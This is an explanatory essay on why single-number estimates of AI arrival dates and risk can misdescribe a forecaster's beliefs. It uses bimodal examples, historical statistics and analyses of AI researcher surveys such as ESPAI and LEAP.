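# Why point estimates of AI timelines and risk can describe no possible world

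## How one number can misdescribe a forecast

Forecasts about artificial intelligence usually reach the public as a single number, either a year in which some advanced form of AI will arrive or a percentage chance that it will cause a catastrophe. Statisticians call such a number a point estimate. Many of these forecasts concern transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world on the scale of an industrial revolution. Nobody knows when it will arrive, so a careful forecaster's belief is a distribution, which assigns a probability to each possible year or outcome.

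A single number is often a reasonable summary of a distribution. If a forecaster thinks 2035 is the most likely year and the odds fall evenly on either side, "2035" describes the forecast fairly. But if the forecaster's belief is split between very different futures, the number may be a year in which they don't expect the event to happen.

In an invented example, a forecaster sees two ways for transformative AI to arrive. On the fast route, present methods are nearly enough, and it arrives between the start of 2028 and the start of 2032. On the slow route, some obstacle takes decades to clear, and it arrives between the start of 2055 and the start of 2065. The forecaster gives each route a 50% chance, treats all dates within a route as equally likely, and assumes for now that transformative AI will eventually arrive. This distribution is bimodal, meaning it has two separate regions of high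 probability with a region of low (here, zero) probability between them.

The mean is the probability-weighted average of the possible dates. The fast route has its midpoint at 2030 and the slow route at 2060, so the mean is ½ × 2030 + ½ × 2060 = 2045. The forecaster gives that year no probability, and the nearest date with any is ten years away. Adding an error bar does not fix this. The standard deviation, the usual measure of spread around the mean, is about 15 years. A reader who hears "2045, give or take 15 years" will probably picture a bell curve. With that mean and standard deviation, the curve would put about 55% of its probability between 2032 and 2055, where the forecaster puts none.

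Other summaries come from the cumulative curve, which gives for each date the probability that transformative AI has arrived by then. In the example, the curve rises from zero at the start of 2028 to 50% at the start of 2032, stays flat for 23 years, then rises again from 2055 and reaches 100% in 2065. A quantile is the date at which the curve reaches a given probability, so the 25% quantile is 2030 and the 75% quantile is 2060. The median is the 50% quantile, with half the probability on each side. Because the curve stays at 50% from 2032 to 2055, every date in that range is a median. Reporting a single median therefore requires a convention, such as using the earliest date, 2032, or the middle of the range, mid-2043.

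Antoine Augustin Cournot (2013) pointed out this defect when he named the median in *Exposition of the Theory of Chances and Probabilities*, first published in 1843. He defined the median as the value for which gamblers betting on a higher result and gamblers betting on a lower one have equal chances. He objected to the older term "probable value" because the median need not be more probable than any other value. He noted that the probability curve can even drop to zero at the median, in which case the quantity never takes that value.

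That leaves the mode, the most probable single value. The fast route's 50% is spread over four years, or 12.5% a year, while the slow route has 5% a year, so any date on the fast route is a mode. The mode is at least a time when something might happen. But it depends on how concentrated each route's probability is, as well as on how likely the route is. The slow route would need more than 71% of the total for the mode to fall in its years. The mode also depends on the size of the intervals. If we count by calendar decade, the 2020s, 2030s, 2050s and 2060s each hold 25%, so no single decade is the most probable.

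### How small changes of belief move the number

Suppose mildly encouraging news raises the forecaster's probability of the fast route from 50% to 55%. The cumulative probability now reaches 50% before the fast route ends, and the median is about 2031.6. If slightly discouraging news instead lowers the probability of the fast route to 45%, the median is about 2055.9. Going from 55% to 45% moves the median 24 years later but the mean only three years later, from 2043.5 to 2046.5.

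| Fast / slow / never | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 55% / 45% / 0% | 2043.5 | 2031.6 |
| 50% / 50% / 0% | 2045 | any date from 2032 to 2055 |
| 45% / 55% / 0% | 2046.5 | 2055.9 |
| 45% / 45% / 10% | infinite or undefined | 2056.1 |

When a little probability moves from one side of a quantile to the other, the quantile shifts by roughly that amount divided by the probability per year at that point. On the slow route, where the probability is 5% a year, moving one percentage point shifts a quantile by about a fifth of a year. In the gap the probability per year is zero, so the median jumps across it. The same ten-point change moves the 25% quantile by less than half a year and the 75% quantile by about one year, because both are away from the gap. The instability is therefore a problem with the median of this particular distribution, not with quantiles in general. The mean is steadier,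 but that is little reason to prefer it, since all of its values lie in the empty years.

Someone who follows only the forecaster's median would see it move from 2031 to 2055 and conclude that the forecaster's confidence had collapsed, even though the forecaster had barely changed their mind.

### When the answer may be "never"

So far the forecaster has assumed that transformative AI will arrive at some point, but it might not. *What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?*, a short note on forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI with human-level abilities in every area), mentions a different catastrophe happening first and an indefinite ban on development as possible reasons. Suppose the forecaster puts 10% on "never" and 45% on each route.

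The mean arrival date is no longer an ordinary number. It is infinite if "never" counts as a date infinitely far away, and undefined if "never" has no date. Substituting some distant year does not help, because the mean then depends on the year chosen. If "never" counts as the year 2200, the mean is 2060.5, and if it counts as the year 3000, the mean is 2140.5. A forecaster who rules out "never" can still get an infinite mean, as Cournot observed of quantities with no upper limit. For example, if the chance of waiting longer than *t* years is 1/*t* (for *t* of one or more), arrival is certain and the median wait is two years, but the mean wait is infinite.

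The median is still defined, because it depends only on how much probability lies beyond it, not on how far beyond. But it moves to about 2056, because the cumulative probability reaches only 45% by 2032 and the other five points have to come from the slow route. If "never" had more than half the probability, there would be no median date.

Forecasters can avoid the infinite mean by reporting a conditional mean, the average over only those futures in which transformative AI arrives. In the 45/45/10 case, that mean is again 2045, which falls between the two routes. Medians can also be conditional, and the difference can be large. If a forecaster puts 10% on "never" and favours the fast route 55 to 45 given arrival, the median given arrival is 2031.6. With "never" included, the fast route has only 49.5% of the total probability, and the median is about 2055.1. Both figures correctly summarise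 the same belief, and readers could rarely tell from a headline which one was reported.

People are even less precise in casual speech. The note on two-year timelines starts with its author's confusion about the phrase "I have a two-year AGI timeline". The author first thought it referred to the mean, but later decided that most people intend the median, because forecasting sites and surveys tend to use the median when they define their terms. A reader replied that they usually think in terms of the mode, which tends to give earlier dates. The summary a forecaster has reason to offer depends partly on how someone will later score the forecast.

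These readings can differ widely even for a distribution with a single peak. Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, an essay on planning when arrival dates are deeply uncertain, reproduces a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*. He forecasts when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The distribution peaks in 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then, because so much of the probability lies in a long tail of later years. His median is 2030, and the central 80% of the distribution runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. Counting from 2026, he could say "two years" (the mode) or "four years" (the median) without changing his forecast. *Broad Timelines* calls "four years" a poor summary too, since almost everyone would hear it as "between three and five".

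Forethought goes further and suggests that a substantial part of the disagreement about timelines comes from people describing different parts of similar distributions. This is plausible, because the forecaster in the running example could truthfully tell one audience "there is an even chance that it comes before 2032" and another "there is an even chance that nothing happens until 2055", and the two audiences might well think they had heard opposing experts. But the essay does not measure how much of the disagreement this explains, and it clearly does not explain all of it. The essay also shows that three forecasters gave very different medians in 2023 when they answered an identical question about AI able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs.

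### Three complaints that need separating

Critics of single-number forecasts tend to conflate several objections. One, which applies to 2045, is that the number falls where there is little or no probability. Statisticians met this problem in the nineteenth century when they averaged human measurements. The Belgian astronomer and statistician Adolphe Quetelet built a science of society around the "average man", a figure whose every trait was the average for the population. *Statut de la Dispersion* (Armatte, 2010) recounts his own example of the limits of averaging, an army that mixes a regiment of very tall cuirassiers with a regiment of much shorter chasseurs. Quetelet wrote that one can always compute an arithmetic average of their heights, but it will not be a true mean. The demographer Louis-Adolphe Bertillon later warned against such artificial groupings, citing the conscripts of the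 Doubs, in eastern France, whom he suspected of being two populations of different stock.

The economist Francis Ysidro Edgeworth distinguished two kinds of mean in 1885, in a passage that Armatte quotes. When astronomers measure one star many times, the mean represents the star's real position, and the errors scatter around it. When officials measure many different men, the mean only describes the group. The 2045 forecast is the second kind of mean. It summarizes a fast route and a slow route, and the forecaster is certain that transformative AI will not arrive in 2045 by either. It is easy to mistake for the first kind because transformative AI, if it comes, will have one true arrival date, just as the star has one position.

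An impossible value can still be the right answer to some questions. Someone who promises to pay a fixed sum every year from the start of 2027 until transformative AI arrives will pay for either one to five years or 28 to 38. The average over those possibilities is 18 years, which is the correct figure for pricing the promise. An insurer with thousands of such promises on unrelated events could also rely on the average in practice, because the long and short cases would balance out. Transformative AI arrives at most once, so there are no other cases to offset the result.

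Numbers that are each reasonable alone may also be impossible together, which was Cournot's objection to Quetelet's "average man". In *A Treatise on Man and the Development of His Faculties*, Quetelet compared the average man's place in a nation to the centre of gravity in a body, and thought that fully determining his traits would yield a "type of perfection". According to *Quetelet and the emergence of the behavioral sciences* (Jahoda, 2015), Quetelet first regarded this man as a fiction and only later as a genuine type. Cournot replied that if you average each side separately over many right triangles, the three averages generally won't make a right triangle. For example, sides of 3, 4 and 5 make a right triangle, as do sides of 5, 12 and 13, but the averages are 4, 8 and 9, and 4² + 8² is 80 while 9² is 81. The two triangles also have a mean area of 18, while a right triangle with short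 sides of 4 and 8 has an area of 16. Cournot called the average man "simply impossible", since a man with the average height, weight and strength of a population might likewise be unable to live.

This problem can arise without a two-peaked belief, even when each figure looks reasonable. Suppose a forecaster divides the path to transformative AI into two stages, and thinks that each independently has a 60% chance of taking two years and a 40% chance of taking 20. The median for each stage is two years, and adding these medians gives four years. The median for the whole path is 22 years, because both stages go quickly in only 36% of cases. Means do add correctly, to 18.4 years, but no combination of stages takes exactly that long.

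Means can also mislead when one quantity depends on another along a curve. Suppose the forecaster in the running example expects something to grow tenfold each decade, starting from 1 in 2030. With each route placed at its midpoint for simplicity, the quantity is 1 if AI arrives by the fast route in 2030 and 1,000 if it arrives by the slow route in 2060, so its mean is about 500. But under the forecaster's growth assumption, it would be only about 32 in 2045, the mean arrival date, and would not reach 500 until 2057. A report that gave the mean date beside the mean size would describe a world that the forecaster's own assumptions rule out. Working out whole scenarios before summarising them avoids this inconsistency, whereas a date that falls in a gap calls for a different summary or more than one. The same caution applies when the two routes are two people's views and someone averages them.

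A probability such as 10% is a weight attached to an outcome, so it is not at fault for matching neither a world where AI causes a catastrophe nor one where it doesn't. A 50% chance of heads likewise does not predict that the coin will land on its edge. When a question has two possible answers, one percentage gives the entire distribution, because a forecaster who puts 10% on catastrophe must put 90% on its absence. A mean date of 2045 leaves the distribution unknown, since a forecaster who spreads all their belief evenly between 2040 and 2050 can have the same mean as one who rules out those years.

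## Whether beliefs about AI arrival really have two peaks

The running example assumes a fast route, a slow route and nothing in between, and some people who forecast AI describe their beliefs in roughly this way. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025), a debate with Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Abram Demski said that his timelines were "split into roughly two scenarios, the shorter and the longer". According to Benson-Tilsen, Demski gave a 60% chance of general AI arriving by 2030. Demski said that his median was decades away after he talked to Benson-Tilsen, and less than ten years away after he talked to Daniel Kokotajlo.

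### Why progress might come soon or much later

One of Demski's reasons is that he doubts whether present methods are the right ones. In 2016 he privately gave even odds that deep learning, which trains large artificial neural networks on data, could lead to general intelligence. Language models then became fluent without much of the understanding he had expected to accompany fluency. Perhaps today's models already work in a crude form, as the first aeroplanes did, and refinement will add the missing abilities. Or perhaps fluency requires less general intelligence than people had assumed, so fluent models are weak evidence that general intelligence is close. In that case, reaching it would still require new ideas, which could take decades to find.

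His other reason is that the resources behind recent progress cannot keep growing at their present rate. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, which Benjamin Todd updated in October 2026, explains that AI has improved because developers use more computing power and employ more researchers each year. The computing power available for AI now triples annually. But AI chips already take up about half of the most advanced production at TSMC, which makes the leading ones, so supply will soon grow only as fast as TSMC can build factories. Those factories need machines that only ASML makes. Todd thinks this could limit growth in chip production to 20% a year from 2029. If chips also become 30% more efficient each year, computing power will grow by a little over 50% a year, and a tenfold increase will take more than five years instead of about two.

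Electricity is another limit, since another tenfold increase in AI chips between 2028 and 2030 would require 40% or more of the US electricity supply. The research workforce cannot keep doubling every one to three years either. If growth in computing power and the workforce both slow sharply, Todd estimates, progress that used to take two years could take five to seven. Either AI becomes good enough by about 2028–2032 to pay for its own expansion and do much of the research, or the yearly chance of a breakthrough falls.

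Vladimir Nesov reaches a similar view in *Slowdown After 2028*, where he estimates that repeating this decade's growth in training computation would take until about 2050. In a 2026 note, he gave a rough estimate that the largest practical models would grow tenfold in parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) between 2025 and 2026, tenfold again by 2028, and tenfold again by 2032, with each step taking twice as long as the previous one.

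Demski's two reasons reinforce each other. If 2030 passes without transformative AI, growth will be slower from then on, and the failure will also be evidence that deep learning was the wrong approach.

Both arguments have weak points. Todd concedes that progress would slow gradually and that trillions of dollars in AI revenue might overcome the bottlenecks. Electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI, so companies could pay two or three times as much for it. Nesov's figures also allow for much larger models in the early 2030s, which are already empty years in the running example.

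### A falling chance does not make a second peak

Even if the slowdown happens as described, it only explains why the probability drops after 2030. Dwarkesh Patel made the same argument about computing power in a 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast. He wrote that it was "either this decade or bust", then corrected this to a lower probability per year after that. He called the resulting distribution lognormal, which means it has one peak and a long right tail.

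Whether beliefs about AI arrival have a second peak depends on how the hazard rate, *h*, changes over time. The hazard rate is the chance of arrival per year given that AI has not arrived yet. If *S* is the chance that it has not arrived yet, the overall probability of arrival per year is *h* × *S*. The slope of that curve is *S* × (*h*′ − *h*²), where *h*′ is the rate at which the hazard changes, so the curve rises only while the hazard grows by more than its own square each year. At a hazard of 4% a year, that means growth of more than 0.16 percentage points a year. If the hazard falls after 2030 and never rises again, there is no second peak, however steep the fall.

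Todd's rough numbers have no obvious gap. He gives 40% to a fast scenario, 30% to a medium one in which transformative AI arrives before 2036, and 30% to everything else, and warns that these can shift by 25 percentage points depending on the day. If the fast scenario runs to the end of 2029, the probability of arrival averages about 12% a year until then and 5% a year for the next six years. The remaining 30% would also average 5% a year only if all of it fell within the six years after that.

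A second peak requires something to make the hazard rise again. Nesov's 2050 might provide that if total computation is what matters, but the growth would be spread over two decades. A project with a long and fairly predictable lead time would be a better candidate. A 2023 review of forecasting models by the research group Epoch AI includes one for whole brain emulation, which means copying a human brain in software. The model gives a 1% chance of success by 2030, 25% by 2050 and 88% by 2100, with a median of 2064, so most of its probability falls after 2050. However, it forecasts when emulation becomes possible, not when transformative AI arrives, and when Epoch's staff divided their trust among five models, they gave this one 3%.

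By contrast, one of the review's models based on long-run historical patterns gives 11% by 2050 and 20% by 2100, or less than 0.2% a year in the second half of the century. Epoch interpreted such tails as futures that need several breakthroughs nobody has yet foreseen. AI would arrive later in those futures, but they don't form a separate peak in the distribution.

Benson-Tilsen asked Demski, "Why no smear?" He questioned why the missing ingredient should be either one more large increase in computing power or decades of work, when it could be one small change to the algorithms, several, or a great many. He thinks forecasters should spread their probability widely, because general intelligence probably needs several new ideas and he sees little evidence that researchers already have most of them. In an earlier essay, *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, he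 guessed a median of around 2075 with a long tail, and wrote that if he built a model, he might start with a mixture of Erlang distributions.

An Erlang distribution describes the wait for a fixed number of events that occur at random. Suppose breakthroughs come once a decade on average. If AI needs exactly four more, the probability of arrival peaks 30 years from now. If it needs only one, the probability is highest at the start and falls from then on. If any number from one to six is equally likely, the yearly probability starts at about 1.7%, stays close to that for two decades and then declines. A forecaster who expects a late peak therefore has to be fairly confident that more than one or two breakthroughs are missing.

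Smearing does not always remove the second peak, though. Suppose the slow route in the running example becomes a bell curve centred on 2060 with a standard deviation of ten years. The belief still has two peaks, but about 15% of the total probability now lies between 2032 and 2055. Arrival in 2045 is no longer impossible, but it is unlikely, at roughly 0.65%.

Scott Alexander gives another argument against the long gap in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026). He assumes, for the sake of argument, that language models will never become general AI and that a new paradigm is needed. He then applies Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that a wait that has lasted *a* years has an *a*/(*a* + *t*) chance of lasting more than *t* more years. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, appeared nine years ago. By this rule, the next advance of that size has a 50% chance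 of coming within nine years and a 25% chance within three. If the field needs an advance as big as deep learning itself, which he dates to 2010, the figures are 16 years and about five.

In the running example, either version puts more than a third of the probability between 2032 and 2055, where the forecaster puts none. Lindy's law is crude, and its answer depends on which past discovery you count from. A new paradigm might also be insufficient. Alexander answers the objection that later discoveries are harder by arguing that the number of researchers has grown to compensate. His argument still shows that "we need a breakthrough" and "it will take decades" are separate claims, and a forecaster with an empty gap needs evidence for both.

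The case for a high chance of AI arriving in the next few years, followed by a lower chance in later years, is therefore much stronger than the case for a second peak. Someone could still reasonably believe in two peaks, for instance if they take seriously two groups of experts who are confident in quite different dates.

### What happens when the early years pass

In the running example, each year without transformative AI is evidence against the fast route. The forecaster keeps the same assumptions and only rules out the dates that have passed.

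| Start of year, no arrival yet | Chance of fast route | Chance of arrival in the next year | Mean date | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 50% | 12.5% | 2045 | 17 years |
| 2029 | 43% | 14.3% | 2047.4 | 18.4 years |
| 2030 | 33% | 16.7% | 2050.3 | 20.3 years |
| 2031 | 20% | 20% | 2054.3 | 23.3 years |
| 2032 | 0% | 0% | 2060 | 28 years |

In four years the expected date moves back 15 years, from 2045 to 2060, but the chance of arrival in the coming year keeps rising until the fast route runs out. At the start of 2031 the forecaster could truthfully say that the chance of arrival in the next twelve months is the highest it has been, and that the expected date has never been further away. If the forecaster had allowed 10% for "never" and 45% for each route, the chance of "never" would rise to about 18% by 2032.

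In 2027, the forecaster could have announced an even chance of arrival around 2030 and an even chance of saying "2060" in 2032. An outsider who saw only the mean might still accuse the forecaster of pushing the date back whenever it failed to come true. Benson-Tilsen contrasted this sort of belief with drawing balls from an urn, where the chance is the same 10% each year. The expected wait is then always ten years, so the expected date moves back one year for each year that passes.

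The median can jump even without a second peak. Suppose another forecaster gives AI a 10% chance of arriving in each year from 2027 to 2032, if it hasn't already arrived, and a 2% chance in each year after that. The numbers are invented, but the pattern is roughly Patel's. The overall probability of arrival in a given year is always lower than in the year before, and the median is about the start of 2036. If 2032 ends without arrival, the median moves to 2067.

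### Two clusters in a survey of researchers

Survey data provide a partial test of whether researchers' beliefs are split. In the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), the research group AI Impacts asks published AI researchers when two milestones will become possible. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) means that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and full automation of labor (FAOL) means that they can do so for every occupation.

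Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 responses. Each person had answered three questions about a milestone. Adamczewski fitted a curve to each person's answers to estimate their probability for any year, then plotted how these probabilities were distributed across respondents. For FAOL by 2040 or 2060, a large majority were close to zero, with a thin spread of higher values. For 2080 and 2100, there were two big clusters, one near 0% and one near 100%. For 2500, most respondents were nearly certain, but a sizeable minority were not. The HLMI answers followed a milder version of this pattern and did not split strongly in two at any date.

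The FAOL clusters represent a split between people. A group's average is 50% if half say 2% and half say 98%, or if everyone says 50%, but only in the second case are most people undecided. The histogram rules out the second case for FAOL, but it doesn't show whether any individual researcher expects automation to come either early or late, with a gap between.

Researchers' probabilities for AI arriving by a given year can form two clusters even if the researchers don't favour two separate periods. If a hundred people were each sure of the date to within a few years, and their dates were spaced evenly from 2030 to 2130, about half would give a probability near 0% for arrival by 2080 and about half would give one near 100%. Two clusters will appear whenever each person's uncertainty is much smaller than the disagreement between people.

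The way the questions were worded may also explain some of the split. AI Impacts asked half the respondents how likely FAOL was within a fixed number of years, and asked the other half how many years it would take to become 10%, 50% or 90% likely. In the first group, the median probability of FAOL within 50 years was 10%, and about one person in seven gave a probability above 60%. In the second group, about one in seven thought FAOL was 90% likely within 35 years. The cluster near 100% in 2080 therefore probably comes mostly from the second group. For HLMI within 40 years, the middle 70% of direct answers ranged from 10% to 95%, with a median of 50%, which is consistent with the lack of a sharp split for HLMI.

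The survey could hardly have revealed two peaks in one person's beliefs. Each person gave only three answers, too few to locate two peaks, and earlier analyses fitted those answers with a gamma distribution, which never has more than one peak.

### Distributions with one peak and a long tail

Forecasters who publish a full distribution give more direct evidence. Daniel Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil, whose 2023 medians for the automation of remote jobs were so far apart, each drew one. Cotra had built the best-known model of AI timelines based on the computing power of brains, and Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, is a prominent defender of longer timelines. The philosopher Toby Ord reproduced their curves in a March 2026 essay for Forethought and points out that all three have the same shape, a single peak and a long right tail, stretched by different amounts. The curves overlap a good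 deal, and Kokotajlo's has since moved later and Erdil's earlier.

Three people are a small sample, and someone drawing a curve by hand may prefer a smooth one. But these forecasters hold strong and opposing views and could have drawn two peaks, and none of them did.

Ord argues that everyone should have a broad distribution of about this shape. His main reason is that well-informed people disagree. A forecaster with a narrow range must believe that equally able rivals are very unlikely to see the matter more clearly, even though that should happen about half the time between equals. The experts also come from different fields, and no one person can judge all their evidence. His other reason is that many of the experts who seem most committed to one side have broad distributions themselves. His own median for transformative AI is 2038, with a central 80% range from three to a hundred years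 away.

This is a good argument against confidence in any narrow set of years. It also applies to the empty gap in the running example, because a forecaster who gives 2032–2055 no probability is sure that everyone who expects AI in those years is wrong. It is a weaker argument for one particular shape of distribution. Ord suggests that a mixture of the three experts' distributions would be a reasonable forecast, and that mixture has no deep valley because the curves are wide and overlap. If the experts were each confident of a different decade, mixing their distributions would produce several peaks. The argument also assumes that the experts are about equally reliable, which someone with a strong view about deep learning might dispute.

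If Ord is right about the shape, a single-number estimate no longer falls in an impossible year, but it can still mislead. In the example with a 10% hazard until the end of 2032 and 2% after that, the median was about the start of 2036. Raising the early hazard to 12% moves the median to mid-2032, and lowering it to 8% moves it to mid-2042. Nobody can tell a yearly chance of 8% from one of 12% with much confidence, yet the two medians are ten years apart. The median moves this much because, again, little probability lies around it, here only about 1% a year after 2032.

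The most probable year for AI's arrival may not fall in the most probable presidential term. Kokotajlo's current distribution peaks in 2028, during the present US term. But when Ord divides that distribution by term, the present term gets 28%, the next 35%, the one after that 13%, and everything later 24%. Each year in the next term is less likely than 2028, but their combined probability is higher than the present term's.

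## Asking for a date and drawing a curve through the answers

Few forecasters draw a whole distribution by hand, as Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil did. Surveys usually ask each person for two or three numbers, and an analyst then draws a curve through them. Both steps can change a forecast before anyone reduces it to a headline year.

### Two ways of asking

A survey can ask a fixed-years question ("how likely is it by 2043?") or a fixed-probabilities question ("by what year is it 50% likely?"). In theory the choice shouldn't matter, because either answer is one point on the forecaster's cumulative curve. Someone who thinks arrival by 2043 is 50% likely should also name 2043 as the 50% year.

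In practice, the form of the question matters a lot. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round of ESPAI, which 2,778 AI researchers answered. AI Impacts gave a random half of them the fixed-years form for every timing question, and the other half the fixed-probabilities form. For HLMI, the fixed-years group's combined forecast reached 50% after 34 years, and the fixed-probabilities group's after 17.

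Counting from 2023, those dates are 2057 and 2040. Grace and colleagues gave the two forms equal weight and published 2047, which matches neither group's forecast. The 17-year difference between the forms is larger than the 13 years the published date moved between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Comparing the two surveys is still fair, since both used both forms. But if AI Impacts had used only one form in 2023, the published date would have been seven years earlier or ten years later.

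The fixed-years form gave later dates in the 2016 and 2022 surveys too, and the effect also appears in questions about things other than HLMI. Adamczewski shows it in the raw answers about retail salespeople, one of the occupations in the survey. In the fixed-probabilities group, 85% of respondents gave 2043 or earlier as the year by which that job had a 50% chance of being automatable. The fixed-years group gave a median probability of only 50% for 2043.

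Grace and colleagues do not know which form is more accurate. A researcher who doubts that HLMI is coming can enter 0% for every year in the fixed-years form, and at least 15% of respondents entered 0% for the first ten years. The same researcher has to name a date in the fixed-probabilities form. That might make its forecasts earlier, though we can't tell from the survey whether it does.

### Every task by 2047, every occupation by 2116

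ESPAI's two milestones, HLMI for every task and FAOL for every occupation, provide a second test of how wording affects forecasts. Both questions exclude work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and concern feasibility rather than adoption. The combined forecast gives a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of FAOL by 2116.

It is hard to imagine one world in which both dates are right. An occupation is a collection of tasks, or one complicated task, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply, it is unclear why they would need another 69 years to be able to do every occupation. If anything, FAOL should come first, because some tasks are not part of any occupation.

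The two-stage example showed that separate medians do not always combine into a possible scenario, but that does not make these two forecasts consistent. If HLMI implies FAOL, then anyone with consistent beliefs must think FAOL at least as likely as HLMI by any given year. The combined forecasts break this rule, since HLMI reaches 50% in 2047, while FAOL does not reach even 20% until 2051 in Adamczewski's recalculation of the original method.

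Different random groups answered the two questions (1,714 people for HLMI and 774 for FAOL), so no one necessarily contradicted themselves. But random groups of that size should hold similar views on average, which suggests that the difference between the questions caused most of the gap. The gap was also more than 60 years in each of the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys.

Grace and colleagues say they cannot account for the gap, but offer several possible explanations. If the two milestones are the same event, the gap is due entirely to wording. But only in the HLMI question are respondents told to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption", so they may have allowed for wars and other disasters when answering the FAOL question. The FAOL question also comes after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and after a request to name an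 occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may make full automation seem further away. Some respondents may also have assumed that occupations include physical work but tasks do not, or may have answered about adoption despite the instruction.

Disruption alone cannot explain much of the gap. Suppose researchers give HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 if nothing disrupts science. For FAOL to stay below 20% by then, they would have to put the chance of a major disruption above 60%. Thinking about particular jobs seems a more plausible explanation, but the survey did not vary the question order in a way that would isolate its effect.

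Careless drafting does not obviously explain these effects either. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, the team had trial respondents talk through what they thought each question meant, and it has kept several versions of some questions because early rounds showed that wording mattered. In the 2025 journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues count these effects as evidence that even the combined answers may not be accurate.

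Most readers never see the discrepancy. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cite the 2023 survey and found seven that gave a date for either milestone. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both the HLMI and FAOL dates.

### From three answers to a curve

Three answers leave most years without a probability, so the analyst needs a rule for filling in the rest. ESPAI uses the gamma distribution, a family of curves that statisticians often use for waiting times. A gamma curve starts at the present, has at most one peak, and tails off to the right. Two numbers determine it, one for its shape and one for how far it stretches.

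The median answers to the HLMI question in the fixed-probabilities form were 10% within five years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. Suppose one researcher gave those answers. A computer tries many pairs of values for the two numbers that define a curve. For each resulting curve, it takes the difference between the researcher's probability and the curve's at 5, 20 and 50 years, squares the differences and adds the squares. It keeps the curve with the smallest total. Once every respondent has a curve, the analysts average the curves year by year to get the combined forecast.

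A curve with two adjustable numbers can pass through two points exactly, but usually not three. For this researcher, the gamma curve through the second and third points comes close to the first, giving about 9% within five years where the researcher said 10%. Adamczewski ranked the fits and found the middle one acceptable, but roughly the worst 15% were very poor. In those cases the curve tends to match two of the points and miss the third, which is always the 10% or the 90% point. One respondent gave a milestone a 10% chance of taking more than 150 years, and the fitted curve reduced that to 0.02%.

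This happens because squared differences count a move from 90% to 99.98% as a miss of ten percentage points, the same as a move from 50% to 60%, although the first move nearly rules out a possibility that the respondent took seriously. Adamczewski recommends measuring error with log loss instead, which penalises misses like the first much more heavily. He also built flexible curves that pass through all three points.

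Neither repair changed the combined forecast much. Adamczewski suggests this is because most of the individual fits were already acceptable, but says he does not fully understand it. For someone who wants only the survey's average, the choice of curve therefore matters little, and much less than the choice of question. It matters more to anyone who wants to know what individual researchers believe. A flexible curve can pass through every answer a researcher gave, but its shape between those answers is still invented, and Adamczewski designed his to be simple and smooth.

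Gamma curves also cannot represent "never", because every one of them eventually reaches 100%. The fixed-probabilities form has the same problem, because a respondent who gives "never" more than a 10% chance cannot honestly give a date for the 90% question. Some may have typed an enormous number instead. On the question of how long it would take for FAOL to become 90% likely, 85% of the answers were 500 years or less, but the mean was about a million years.

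The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, usually asks experts for three quantiles of an uncertain quantity, the 25%, 50% and 75% points (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Respondents drag values on a chart or type them in, and the analysts discard sets of answers that are out of order. They then fit a gamma curve if the quantity has a limit on one side only, as a waiting time does, or a beta curve if it has limits on both sides, as a percentage does. A beta curve can pile up probability at both ends of its range, but it cannot have two separate peaks in between.

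Half of a forecaster's probability lies below the 25% point or above the 75% point. The curve alone determines how that half is spread out, and Murphy and colleagues warn that their results may be less reliable in those ranges. They therefore also publish summaries that need no curve, such as how much the experts' medians differ.

### What three quantiles cannot show

The middle of the distribution can be just as badly wrong. Suppose the forecaster in the running example fills in LEAP's form with 2030 as the 25% point and 2060 as the 75% point. The median can be any date in the gap, and the forecaster enters 2045.

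An analyst who sees 2030, 2045 and 2060 has no reason to suspect a gap, because the dates are evenly spaced and a bell curve centred on 2045 with a standard deviation of about 22 years fits them exactly. That curve puts about 39% of its probability between 2032 and 2055, where the forecaster puts none. It also puts about 21% before the start of 2027, which is already in the past.

Three quartiles put a quarter of the probability before the first date, a quarter in each of the two intervals between the dates, and a quarter after the last. They don't specify how the probability is spread within each interval. In the running example, the quarter between 2030 and 2045 falls entirely in the first two years, and the quarter between 2045 and 2060 falls entirely in the last five. But the bell curve spreads both quarters fairly evenly.

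A gamma curve gives no probability to past dates, because it starts at the present. But it does worse in the gap. If the analyst counts years from the start of 2027 and uses LEAP's fitting method, the best gamma curve puts about 46% of its probability between 2032 and 2055. It also misses the forecaster's quartiles, putting them in late 2032, mid-2042 and late 2060. It gives 2027 a higher probability than any other year, although the forecaster has ruled 2027 out.

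The choice of median also matters. A forecaster with the same belief could enter 2032 instead of 2045, and the answers 2030, 2032 and 2060 would suggest an early peak with a long tail. A median of 2055 would suggest a late peak with some chance of an early arrival.

A better fitting method cannot recover a two-peaked curve from three quartiles alone. The simplest smooth curve with two adjustable peaks combines two bell curves and needs five numbers: a centre and a width for each peak, and the share of the probability in the first peak. Many different combinations of those five numbers produce the same three quartiles.

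### Questions that could reveal a gap

Several other forms of question would do better in the running example, though some only if the survey's designer is lucky with the dates.

| What the survey asks for | Answers in the running example | Does the gap show? |
|---|---|---|
| Chance by the start of 2037, 2047 and 2067 | 50%, 50%, 100% | Yes, from 2037 to 2047 |
| Chance by the start of 2030, 2050 and 2070 | 25%, 50%, 100% | No |
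| 25%, 50% and 75% points | 2030, any date from 2032 to 2055, 2060 | No |
| 40% and 60% points | early 2031, 2057 | Yes |
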